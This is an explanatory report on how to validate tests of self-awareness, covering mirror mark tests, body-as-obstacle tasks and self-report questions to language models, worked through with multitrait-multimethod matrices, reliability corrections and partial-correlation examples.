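# Convergent and Discriminant Validity in Building Tests of Self-Awareness

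## What a self-awareness test claims and what could produce a pass without it

Most researchers define self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, which means noticing one's body, thoughts or behaviour and taking them as one's own. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on human adults relies on what people report about themselves. Infants and animals give no such reports, so the tester has to pick a behaviour and argue that self-awareness produced it. Language models, which are AI programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, will by contrast describe themselves at any length, so the tester has to find out what the descriptions depend on.

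### The main kinds of test

The best-known test of self-awareness is the mark test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in *Chimpanzees* (1970). *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), his longer account, gives the procedure. Gallup kept each of four wild-born chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised each animal, took the mirror away, and painted an odourless red dye on the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear. Once the animal had recovered, he counted how often it touched the marked skin, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold when the mirror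 came back. Chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors, marked in the same way, made no such touches. Gallup also found no sign of self-recognition in three species of macaque, even after as much as 21 days with a mirror.

Gallup saw animals touch dye on their own faces and concluded that they had a self-concept, which is a much larger claim. Shmuely (2026), in *Simian Selves*, a history of how the experiment entered animal law, quotes his description of it as "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form".

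The psychologist Beulah Amsterdam devised a version of the mark test for human infants in 1972, independently of Gallup. The mother put rouge on the side of the child's nose, and the child then faced a mirror. Infants begin to touch the mark at roughly 18 to 24 months, according to *Just Before I Recognize Myself*. *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, by Bard, Todd and colleagues, traces how the two versions came to differ. Animal researchers kept Gallup's assumptions while child researchers adopted others, so "passed the mark test" does not always mean the same thing in the two literatures.

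A body-as-obstacle test is a task that the subject can solve only by realising that its own body is in the way. In the blanket version, an experimenter asks a toddler to hand over the blanket the toddler is standing on. In the shopping-cart version, a blanket hangs from the back of a toy cart, so a child who reaches for the handle steps on the blanket and stops the cart from moving. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, adapted the idea for dogs, which stood on a small mat and had to pick up an object and give it to their owner. In the test condition the experimenters fixed the object to the mat, and in the main control condition they fixed it to the ground. A dog that steps off the mat merely because the object will not move should do so in both conditions. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their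 bodies are obstacles to success*, explain that the method is attractive because the subject need not recognise an image or care about a mark.

Confidence and opt-out tests concern knowledge rather than the body. In a typical opt-out test, a monkey judges which of two patches on a screen contains more dots. A correct choice earns food, a wrong one brings a delay, and a third response lets the animal skip the trial for a smaller but certain reward. If it skips mainly the trials it would have got wrong, the tester infers that it has some access to its own uncertainty. People and language models can instead state how confident they are, and the tester checks how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity.

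The newest and least uniform self-awareness tests ask language models questions about themselves. A tester may ask a model what it is, what it can do, how it would respond to some other prompt, or whether the present conversation is a test. The ability to tell a test from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. Many of these questions are meant to test introspection, which for a language model means reporting facts about itself by accessing its own states rather than inferring those facts from text or general knowledge. The score is usually the share of answers that match what the tester can establish about the model by other means.

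### From a score to a construct

Self-awareness, like memory or self-control, is what psychologists call a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test scores. In *Comparative psychometrics*, Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) point out that animal researchers can measure how individuals vary in their performance on tasks, but must infer the ability behind that performance.

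The strength of the inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which its scores reflect the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They observed that some tests can be checked against a criterion. For example, if a multiple-choice spelling test is to replace dictation, one can give both to the same pupils and compare the results. Construct validity becomes an issue when no available criterion is fully adequate. This is the case with self-awareness, since there is no group of chimpanzees already known to be self-aware on which to try a new test.

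Their alternative was to ask what else a score correlates with and what it doesn't. They imagined a test, X, on which high scorers sweat more at the palms when told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or high scorers might simply care more about academic success. If X measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and lose more of their intellectual efficiency when given painful electric shocks. If it measures academic ambition, scores should vary with social class and career aims. In the imagined data, the first set of predictions holds and the second fails, so the results favor the anxiety interpretation.

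Academic ambition is a rival trait here, meaning an ability or state, other than the one the test is meant to measure, that could by itself produce a high score. For self-awareness tests, the obvious rival traits are general intelligence, motivation and language skill. Researchers have not been diligent in ruling these out. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few have followed the 1955 advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that most cognitive tasks for animals have hardly been evaluated in this way.

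Without a perfect criterion, researchers can still start from a poor measure and develop a better one. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with it, and then found that the mercury gave steadier results than the hand did. Whether self-awareness research can do the same depends on whether its measures agree in a similar way to mercury and touch.

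### What could lie behind one pass on the mark test

A chimpanzee that looks into a mirror and touches the dye on its brow may not be using the mirror to find the mark. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, noted that in the successful experiments the period without the mirror always came first, only hours after the anaesthetic. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway, so the number of touches might have risen because the animals were waking up. The arrival of a mirror might also excite them into doing more of everything. The marked ear might itch, or a person in the room might unintentionally encourage the right movement.

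Gallup's mirror-naive chimpanzees partly answer this, since they too were recovering and did not touch the marks. But they also behaved as though they had met a stranger, and that distraction alone may have made them touch their faces less. Heyes proposed a fuller experiment in which nobody is present during testing and observers later count touches from video on the marked ear and eyebrow and on the unmarked ones, with and without the mirror. The results would show that the animal found the mark by looking only if it touched the marked side more than the unmarked side when the mirror was present, but not when it was absent. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, maintain that later refinements of method have confirmed self-recognition in great apes.

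Heyes also argued that even if the chimpanzee did use the mirror to find a mark on its own head, this would not imply a self-concept. Better controls cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the behaviour requires of the animal. The rival traits matter here because they might produce the same behaviour without a self-concept.

The first thing that could produce a pass without self-awareness is general problem-solving. The reflection moves whenever the animal does, so an animal quick to learn regularities of any kind could learn that a certain arm movement brings the reflected hand to the red patch in the mirror. It would need a rule connecting movements with sights, but whether it would also need anything like the thought "that is me" is an open question. Rewards can also teach an animal a cruder rule. Anderson and Gallup are right to distinguish sharply between spontaneous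 passes and those that experimenters have tried to produce by conditioning, because a trained habit of touching marks is little evidence of why an untrained animal would touch them.

Skill with mirrors could also produce a pass. Reaching for something visible only in a mirror takes practice, and *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* treats this instrumental use of mirrors as a separate topic of study from self-recognition. Gallup's answer to this explanation was that monkeys can learn to find food and other objects with a mirror, yet do not respond to marks on themselves. That is decent evidence that ordinary mirror skill is not enough to pass, but it does not rule out that chimpanzees have more of the skill, or a more flexible kind.

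Interest in marks is unlikely by itself to lead an animal to touch a spot it can see only in the mirror, but an animal that recognises itself will still fail if it does not mind having dye on its brow. Among animals that recognise themselves, the test may therefore separate those that care about marks from those that don't. Researchers have started adding a mark on the wrist, where the animal can see it directly, to check whether it cares about marks at all.

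In children, language can also affect the result. In the procedure described in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, the experimenter points to the reflection and asks "Who is that?", and a child who answers with its own name or a first-person pronoun passes without touching the mark. A two-year-old whose parents have often asked this question in front of a mirror has a rehearsed answer. The answer may well express self-recognition, but a child who recognises itself and cannot yet talk can pass only by touching the mark.

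### What could lie behind one correct answer from a language model

Suppose a tester asks a language model whether it would choose a certain £50 or an even chance of £100, and the model says it would take the certain £50. In a fresh conversation, the tester offers the actual choice and the model takes the £50, so what it said about itself was true.

The model's prediction could have matched its choice by luck, since there were only two options. If the tester listed the £50 first both times, a tendency to pick the first option would produce the match. The model's training text contains many discussions in which people prefer the sure thing, and "I would take the £50" is a safe guess about almost anyone. Its developer may have trained it to describe itself as cautious, in which case it repeated a learned description that happens to be accurate. A capable model could also use what it has read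 about language models to infer what a system of its type would probably do, just as an outsider could. Because the question contains the whole choice, the model may have made the choice on the spot and reported the result, which takes no more self-knowledge than choosing does.

None of these possibilities requires the model to consult its own states, and some have no parallel in chimpanzees taking the mark test. A language model's training data very probably included descriptions of the standard tests and discussions of what a self-aware subject ought to say. For a tester, arguably the largest practical difference is that a model may pass because it already knows the right answer, while the traits other than self-awareness that could let an animal pass are mostly abilities.

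### Correlations and what they compare

A single pass is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Scores from many subjects on more than one test can begin to separate them, using correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At +1 the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Most correlations in psychology are well short of either extreme. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test X correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and they count both as support.

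With pass-or-fail tests the calculation is short. Imagine that 100 children take a mark test and a body-as-obstacle test. Thirty-four pass both, 34 fail both, 16 pass only the mark test and 16 pass only the obstacle test, so that 50 pass each. Multiply the two groups that agree, subtract the product of the two that disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (the numbers passing and failing each test):

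(34 × 34 − 16 × 16) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 900 ÷ 2,500 = 0.36

The children who pass one test are somewhat more likely to pass the other. Because each pair of scores comes from one child, this correlation concerns differences between individuals. Calculating it requires a score for every individual, which the early mark-test papers often did not print. Heyes complained that Gallup and his associates gave only the total touches for a whole group, so readers could not tell how many animals contributed to the effect.

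Researchers can also enter a single average score for each species, to see whether species that do well on one test do well on another. The answer may differ from the one for individuals within a species. Comparisons between species are harder to keep fair. Schubiger and colleagues require that every subject be able to perceive the materials, be physically able to handle them, and be motivated enough to take part. A species that meets these preconditions better than the others will tend to score higher on every test.

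In AI studies, each model usually supplies one pair of scores. Collecting a thousand answers from one model makes its scores more precise but doesn't add another pair. Models are also less independent of each other than children are. Several may be successive versions from one developer, trained on much of the same text, so twenty models can amount to far fewer than twenty independent cases.

### The two questions for a test builder

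Anyone who builds or judges a self-awareness test therefore needs to know whether different tests of self-awareness agree, and whether they agree only because they all track some other trait. Agreement between the tests is evidence of convergent validity. Evidence that a test does not merely track another trait is evidence of discriminant validity.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone cannot show which. Vanhooland and colleagues describe self-awareness as having many facets, so a mirror test and an obstacle test might both be sound and still disagree.

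Two tests can also agree for a reason other than self-awareness. Suppose 50 of the same 100 children are advanced talkers who follow instructions well. Of these, 32 pass both tests, 8 pass only the first, 8 pass only the second and 2 fail both. Among the other 50, 2 pass both, 8 pass only the first, 8 pass only the second and 32 fail both. The totals are the same as before, and so is the correlation of 0.36. Yet within each group the correlation is exactly zero (32 × 2 − 8 × 8 = 0). Among children of similar language skill, passing one test gives no indication of passing the other, so the agreement between the tests came entirely from the difference in language. The tester could discover this only by measuring language as well. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix to organise measurements of this sort, in which several traits are each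 tested in several ways.

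## Building and reading the multitrait-multimethod matrix

The matrix is a table of correlations between tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) started from the premise that no test measures a trait alone. An animal's score on the mark test depends on any self-recognition it has, but also on its eyesight, experience of mirrors and tolerance of the testing room. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the testing procedure rather than the trait.

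A tester who measures only one trait or uses only one method cannot separate the effects of trait and method. Two mirror tests may correlate highly because both measure self-awareness or because both use a mirror. The smallest design that can separate these explanations has two traits and two methods, which makes four tests and six correlations.

### Choosing the traits and methods

The tester begins with the trait of interest and adds the traits most likely to be mistaken for it. Traits that are obviously different are of little use. Campbell and Fiske note that a measure of social poise is probably easy to distinguish from one of aesthetic interests, but should also be distinguished from one of leadership. Similarly, showing that a self-awareness test is unrelated to body weight would be easy but unconvincing. Campbell and Fiske also advise including at least two traits that the tester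 expects to be unrelated to each other, because if scores on those two correlate across different methods, the methods probably overlap.

The methods should differ as much as the trait allows in materials, settings, observers and scoring. A mark test with dye on the brow and another with dye on the ear are nearly the same test, so agreement between them is mostly evidence of reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same subject the same score. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, which runs from agreement between the most similar methods of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between the most different ones (validity).

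They regard convergence between two clearly distinct methods as a sufficient minimum. Discriminant validity has no such sufficient minimum. A tester can show that self-awareness scores differ from ability and motivation scores, but cannot show that they differ from boldness scores without measuring boldness.

The matrix requires researchers to measure every trait by every method. Lancaster University's short reference entry, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, notes that this requirement has hindered the procedure's use, and suggests leaving methods out of the design where meeting it is impossible. That makes the study easier to run, but researchers can then no longer detect method variance, which was the main reason for building the matrix.

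Crossing the traits with the methods takes some ingenuity for self-awareness, because researchers don't ordinarily use mirrors to measure motivation. Here is an invented example with 100 chimpanzees, three traits and two methods.

In the mirror tasks, the self-awareness score is the share of marks the animal touches over several mark-test sessions. The general ability score is how often it finds food it can see only in the mirror, and the motivation score is how long it keeps pulling a cord that uncovers the mirror. In the food-box tasks, the self-awareness score comes from a body-as-obstacle test, in which a mat is attached to the lid of a box. The score is how often the animal steps off the mat to open the box. The ability score is the number of unfamiliar latches it can open, and the motivation score is how long it keeps working at a locked box.

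All the numbers in this table are invented. S stands for self-awareness, A for general cognitive ability and M for motivation.

| | S, mirror | A, mirror | M, mirror | S, box | A, box | M, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, mirror (mark test) | (0.80) | | | | | |
| A, mirror (finding food) | 0.40 | (0.75) | | | | |
| M, mirror (pulling cord) | 0.25 | 0.30 | (0.85) | | | |
| S, box (obstacle test) | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.12 | (0.70) | | |
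| A, box (opening latches) | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.18 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| M, box (locked box) | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets form the reliability diagonal, and each is the correlation between a test and a repeat of it. The bold numbers form the validity diagonal, where the trait is the same and the method differs. The three numbers between the mirror tasks (0.40, 0.25 and 0.30) and the three between the food-box tasks (0.50, 0.30 and 0.35) relate different traits under the same method. Campbell and Fiske call these two groups heterotrait-monomethod triangles. The remaining six numbers, on either side of the validity diagonal, relate different traits under different methods and form what they call heterotrait-heteromethod triangles.

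### Applying the criteria

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria and apply them in order. First, the values on the validity diagonal should be significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Meeting this criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and the invented values of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50 meet it.

The data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, which Campbell and Fiske rearranged as a matrix, are a real example of failure. Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, each by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16. But classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, so the raters had apparently formed a general opinion of each child and repeated it for every trait.

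When two tests fail to converge, the rest of the matrix can help explain why. If the obstacle test had correlated 0.05 with the mark test but 0.50 with finding food in a mirror, the tester would have reason to suspect that the obstacle test measures general ability.

Campbell and Fiske give no threshold for "large enough", but one of their examples is a useful benchmark. In a study of 124 first-year students of clinical psychology, the students rated themselves and three teammates on 22 personality traits. For the four traits with the best record, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated between 0.31 and 0.46. Campbell and Fiske considered the study typical of the best validity found in personality ratings, so the invented 0.45 would be a respectable result.

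The next criterion is that a validity value should be higher than every correlation in its row and column between different traits tested by different methods. Self-awareness meets this criterion, since its validity value of 0.45 is higher than 0.35, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.15. Campbell and Fiske admit that the requirement sounds too obvious to need stating, but they found that published tests often failed it, even when the validity values were substantial.

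The classic failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31 with each other. Their correlations with differently constructed subtests of ordinary mental alertness ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. Because the social intelligence subtests correlated slightly more strongly with mental alertness than with each other, there was no case for treating social intelligence as a separate trait. A researcher who had calculated only the correlations among the three subtests would have reported modest convergent validity and missed this problem, and the same could happen with a test of self-awareness.

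A stricter criterion is that a validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits tested by the same method. The mark test passes because 0.45 is higher than its correlations with the other mirror tasks (0.40 and 0.25). The obstacle test fails because it correlates more strongly with opening latches, another food-box task (0.50), than with the mark test, another test of self-awareness (0.45).

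A correlation between self-awareness and ability could come from a shared method or from a real connection between the two. To judge how much comes from the method, one compares the correlation within a method with the matching correlations across methods. Self-awareness and ability correlate 0.50 when both are tested with food boxes, but 0.30 and 0.35 when one is tested with a box and the other with a mirror. If the tests are about equally reliable, the gap of 0.15 to 0.20 roughly indicates how much the boxes add to the correlation, perhaps because both box tests depend on dexterity or a liking for the food.

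Campbell and Fiske show how strongly apparatus can affect scores with E. E. Anderson's 1937 study of rats, which measured hunger, thirst and sex drive with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 on the wheel, about as highly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83 and 0.92). But hunger on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger in the obstruction box. The wheel scores evidently depended much more on how readily a rat runs in a wheel than on what it had been deprived of.

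Campbell and Fiske thought failure on this criterion was the usual case in research on individual differences, so a test that fails should be improved, not necessarily abandoned. The obvious improvement here is to try an obstacle task without a box or food.

Finally, the correlations between traits should follow the same pattern whatever the method. In the invented matrix, self-awareness and ability have the highest correlation, ability and motivation the next highest, and self-awareness and motivation the lowest. This order is the same among the mirror tasks, among the food-box tasks and in both of the triangles that cross methods. If self-awareness had correlated mainly with ability in the mirror tasks and mainly with motivation in the food-box tasks, the two self-awareness tests would probably be measuring different mixtures of traits under the same name.

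However, self-awareness and ability correlate at 0.30 or higher even when the tests share no method, so ability may explain some of the agreement between the two self-awareness tests.

### Correcting for unreliable tests

An unreliable test cannot correlate highly with anything, because part of each score is chance. If the reliabilities are known, one can estimate what the correlation would be between error-free scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the mark test and the obstacle test:

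0.45 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The 0.75 is also the highest correlation that one would expect between these two tests even if they measured exactly the same thing.

Unreliability can make a sound test fail the criteria. Suppose the tester had run only one mark-test session per animal, and the mark test's reliability had been 0.40 instead of 0.80. Its expected correlation with the obstacle test would fall from 0.45 to 0.32. The obstacle test would still correlate 0.35 with finding food in a mirror, so self-awareness would fail the comparison with different traits tested by different methods, even though the tests measure the same traits as before.

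The correction depends on an accurate reliability estimate. Scores from two sessions on the same afternoon will agree partly because the animal was hungry or sleepy in both, so the estimate will be too high and the correction too small. Campbell and Fiske add that when a sample varies little on a trait, both the reliabilities and the correlations involving that trait are lower. They considered this most serious when it affects the traits unequally. This would happen in a colony where, after years of living with mirrors, nearly every animal passed the mark test but the animals still differed widely in ability.

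### The ceiling on pass-or-fail correlations

Many self-awareness tests give only a pass or a fail, and two such tests can reach a correlation of +1 only if the same proportion of subjects passes each. Imagine that 40 of 100 children pass a mark test and 75 pass an obstacle test. The best possible agreement is for all 40 who pass the mark test to pass the obstacle test too. That leaves 35 who pass only the obstacle test, none who pass only the mark test, and 25 who fail both. The formula used earlier for pass-or-fail tests then gives:

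(40 × 25 − 0 × 35) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 75 × 25) = 1,000 ÷ 2,121 = 0.47

In general, if *p* is the lower pass rate and *q* the higher one, the maximum correlation is √(*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *p*))). An observed correlation of 0.36 between these two tests would therefore be about three-quarters of the maximum, so it would be a mistake to call it weak.

The ceiling also distorts comparisons within a matrix. If the pass rate on a language test is also 40%, the correlation between the mark test and the language test can reach 1, while the correlation between the mark test and the obstacle test still cannot exceed 0.47. The self-awareness tests might then look less related to each other than to language only because one of them is easier. A graded score, such as the number of marks touched over several sessions, is better where it is possible to record one. Otherwise, the tester can estimate a tetrachoric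 correlation, which is the correlation between the continuous abilities assumed to lie behind the passes and fails, but this needs a large sample and depends on that assumption.

### Holding ability constant

A partial correlation is the correlation left between two scores once a third has been held constant statistically. Take a different invented result, in which two self-awareness tests correlate 0.45 and each of them correlates 0.60 with a general ability score. Multiply the two correlations with ability, subtract the product from 0.45, and divide by a term that allows for the variation that ability has removed from each test:

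(0.45 − 0.60 × 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.09 ÷ 0.64 = 0.14

Most of the agreement has gone, but there seems to be a little that ability does not account for.

This little may be an illusion, because the calculation holds constant the ability score and not ability itself. Suppose the score has a reliability of 0.70. Each self-awareness test would then correlate 0.60 ÷ √0.70, or 0.717, with an error-free measure of ability, and the remainder becomes:

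(0.45 − 0.717²) ÷ (1 − 0.717²) = −0.064 ÷ 0.486 = −0.13

A small negative remainder most likely means that ability accounts for all of the agreement and that one of the estimates is slightly off. With a reliability of 0.80, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the remainder would have been zero. The uncorrected remainder was 0.14 because the control for ability was unreliable and removed too little of the agreement.

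Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the same thing with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise in hot weather and neither causes the other. Over 120 simulated days, they correlated at 0.49. When the researchers controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. When they controlled for the recorded temperature, it was −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant relationship 92% of the time.

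A larger sample does not help, because it makes the analysis more likely to detect the part of the confound that the unreliable measure missed. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would find a significant remainder when the control actually accounted for everything. With a reliability of 0.40, underlying correlations of 0.3 and 3,000 subjects, the rate was 48%, when it should have been 5%.

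They also reported that errors were most frequent when reliability was moderate, which would mean that a very poor measure of ability might do less harm than a moderately good one. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this result to the assumption that the control and the predictor were equally reliable. When only the control's reliability falls, the spurious correlation that remains always grows. Suppose two self-awareness tests have nothing in common but ability, and each correlates 0.70 with it, so that they correlate 0.49 with each other. Under Zoh and colleagues' formula, controlling for an ability score leaves a correlation of 0.09 if the score's reliability is 0.90, 0.22 if it is 0.70, and 0.37 if it is 0.40. A more reliable ability measure is therefore always worth having, although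 researchers disagree about what a remaining correlation proves even after a perfect correction.

### From reading by eye to latent-variable models

Campbell and Fiske judged their matrices by eye and thought summary statistics neither necessary nor appropriate at that stage. This is manageable with 15 correlations, but the full matrix for the clinical psychology students had 2,145. Judging by eye also doesn't test whether one correlation is really higher than another, or correct the correlations for measurement error.

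Latent-variable models address both problems. A latent variable is estimated from several observed scores rather than observed directly. In the usual model for this kind of matrix, each score is the sum of contributions from the trait, the method and error, and a statistical program estimates the contributions that best reproduce the observed correlations. It can then estimate, for example, how much of the variation in mark-test scores comes from self-awareness and how much from the use of mirrors.

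Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, in which traits may correlate with each other and so may methods, often fails to reach a solution. Sometimes it reaches an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance, even with data simulated to fit the model. Simpler models run better because they restrict the methods, for instance by assuming that the methods are unrelated or by leaving one out, but experts do not agree on which model to use.

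Marsh and colleagues propose a less ambitious model. The tester measures every combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimates one latent variable for each combination, and calculates the correlations among these variables, which gives a matrix corrected for measurement error. The tester then applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to this matrix with formal significance tests. For the pattern criterion, Marsh and colleagues calculate a similarity index, which is the correlation between the list of trait correlations under one method and the same list under another. In the invented matrix, the two lists are 0.40, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50, 0.30, 0.35. The index is above 0.99, but a high value is weak evidence with only three pairs.

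They tried the approach on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, measuring five traits in each of five school subjects. One trait was self-concept, which in this research means a student's opinion of their own ability in a subject, not self-awareness as this report uses the term. The same trait in different subjects correlated 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. The 0.04 difference was statistically detectable only because there were so many students.

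What counts as a "method" depends on what the researcher is interested in. Marsh and colleagues treat trait and school subject as equally important, and point out that when one does better on the within-method comparison, the other must do worse by the same amount. Likewise, a researcher studying how animals use mirrors could treat skill with mirrors as the trait in the invented matrix, and would welcome the correlations among mirror tasks that are a problem for someone studying self-awareness.

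Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 subjects and at least three indicators for each latent variable. The invented design has six combinations of trait and method, so it would need 18 tasks, each given to more than 200 chimpanzees. This is feasible with children, and perhaps with AI models if researchers can find enough reasonably independent ones. Testing that many apes would require many institutions to work together.

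### How many subjects a correlation needs

Simple correlations need fewer subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 85. The standard approximation first converts the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), which is 0.31 for a correlation of 0.3. The number of subjects is then:

((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)² + 3 ≈ 85

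Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Detecting a correlation of 0.45 takes only about 37 subjects, but detecting a correlation of 0.14 that remains after controlling for ability takes about 400.

Detecting a correlation is also easier than showing that it is higher than another, as discriminant validity requires. With 100 subjects, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.28 to 0.59. Chance could easily explain the obstacle test's failure in the invented matrix, where 0.45 fell short of 0.50, and some of the passes as well.

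### A battery for chimpanzees and preschool children

Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) used a design of this kind with apes in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, though they studied executive function rather than self-awareness. Executive function is the set of abilities that lets a person or animal control its own behaviour in pursuit of a goal. They tested inhibition (resisting a tempting but wrong response), working memory and attention shifting with three tasks each, none of which depended on language.

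In the inhibition tasks, subjects had to choose an opaque container over a transparent one in which they could see a reward but not reach it. In the working memory tasks, they had to remember where rewards were while a second task interfered. In the shifting tasks, they had to switch their attention from a feature that had been relevant, such as the type of box, to another, such as the material inside it. The tasks for each ability were designed to look different from one another. Only one format, a choice among boxes, was used for all three abilities, so the design was not fully crossed in Campbell and Fiske's sense and could not isolate the effect of each format.

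The researchers first checked that the tasks produced the expected errors. On the first trial with two boxes, 88% of the children and 85% of the chimpanzees went for the visible reward they could not reach. Most of the other tasks also caused the expected difficulties. The researchers then analysed scores from 185 children, aged three to six, in Scotland and 55 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Kenya and Uganda.

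The tasks did not group by ability as planned. Correlations were low to moderate in both species, and the significant ones were not confined to tasks for the same ability. For each ability, Völter and colleagues compared two models, one in which its three tasks shared a latent variable and one in which they were separate. The shared variable did not improve the fit for any ability in either species.

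They also fitted models to all nine tasks together. In the children, a model with a single common factor did better than one that treated every task as separate, but so did models with two or three factors, and the researchers could not tell from the data which of the three was best. In the chimpanzees, no model did better than treating the tasks as separate. The researchers also ran a looser exploratory analysis, leaving out some tasks that were unsuitable for it, and found one common factor in each species. That factor explained just 16% of the variation in the children's scores and 19% in the chimpanzees'.

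One possible conclusion is that inhibition, working memory and shifting are not separate abilities in these subjects. Völter and colleagues consider this a real possibility, and suggest that the clearer results in human adults may be partly due to tests that resemble each other and share demands on reading and number skills. If so, method variance has been mistaken for a trait. But the peculiarities of each task, or low reliability, could also have hidden a real common ability. The chimpanzees' scores on the inhibition tasks were only moderately consistent between sessions. Their scores on one memory task were highly consistent, yet that task was among those dropped from the exploratory analysis, so unreliability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

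The sample of 55 chimpanzees was also small for a correlational study. By the approximation above, it gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.37 or higher. Völter and colleagues cite advice that correlational studies should have close to 250 subjects, and more for complex latent-variable models. The pandemic cut short their work with the children, and only 95 of the 185 children had usable scores on all nine tasks.

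The first check succeeded and the later ones did not, which may be the most useful finding for someone building a self-awareness test. Nearly all the chimpanzees reached for the visible reward, as a test of inhibition should make them do, but how well a chimpanzee resisted it in one task did little to predict how well it would do in another. Similarly, a mark test may produce the expected behaviour in a group of apes and still be a poor measure of which apes are more self-aware.

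Reaching 250 apes means pooling animals from several sites, which can distort the correlations between tasks. If the animals at one site do better on two tasks because of how they are housed, the pooled scores will correlate even if the tasks are uncorrelated within each site. The two sanctuaries differed significantly on four of the nine tasks, so Völter and colleagues subtracted each site's average from its animals' scores before calculating any correlations.

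## Checking that different tests of self-awareness agree in animals and children

Researchers studying self-awareness rarely fill a whole multitrait-multimethod matrix. Most who have compared tests gave the same individuals only two measures, which yields a single correlation. Readers can still check how precise each correlation is, and whether it could have arisen because the two measures share a method or because scores on both change with age.

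Children begin to pass the mark test and body-as-obstacle tests at about the same time, in the second half of their second year. Some researchers take this as a sign that both depend on one ability, but the evidence is weak because children also learn to run and to put two words together at around that age. A better check is whether, among children of the same age, those who pass one test are more likely to pass the other.

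### Handheld mirrors and a box in great apes

Vanhooland and colleagues gave two self-awareness tasks to 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a zoo in Arnhem, the Netherlands. For the mirror task, they left 16 cm long pieces of plastic covered in mirror foil in the apes' enclosures for five days a week over two weeks. In the weeks before and after, they left transparent pieces of the same shape. They chose small mirrors because more chimpanzees in earlier work had shown self-directed behaviour with small mirrors than with large ones. They did not mark the apes, and scored each one by the number of times it touched its face, groomed itself or scratched itself while looking into the mirror.

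The other task used a wooden box with a lid and a food dispenser inside. The researchers mounted the box on a pole, so an ape had to climb on top to reach the lid and then move off the lid to lift it. Each ape's score was the share of its attempts to open the box that succeeded. The apes had already used the box on the ground and hanging from ropes. In the rope condition, they could sit on the box or on the ropes beside it, and they spent less time on top of the lidded box than on a similar one with holes, which they could empty without getting off. This suggests that they were avoiding sitting where they would block the lid.

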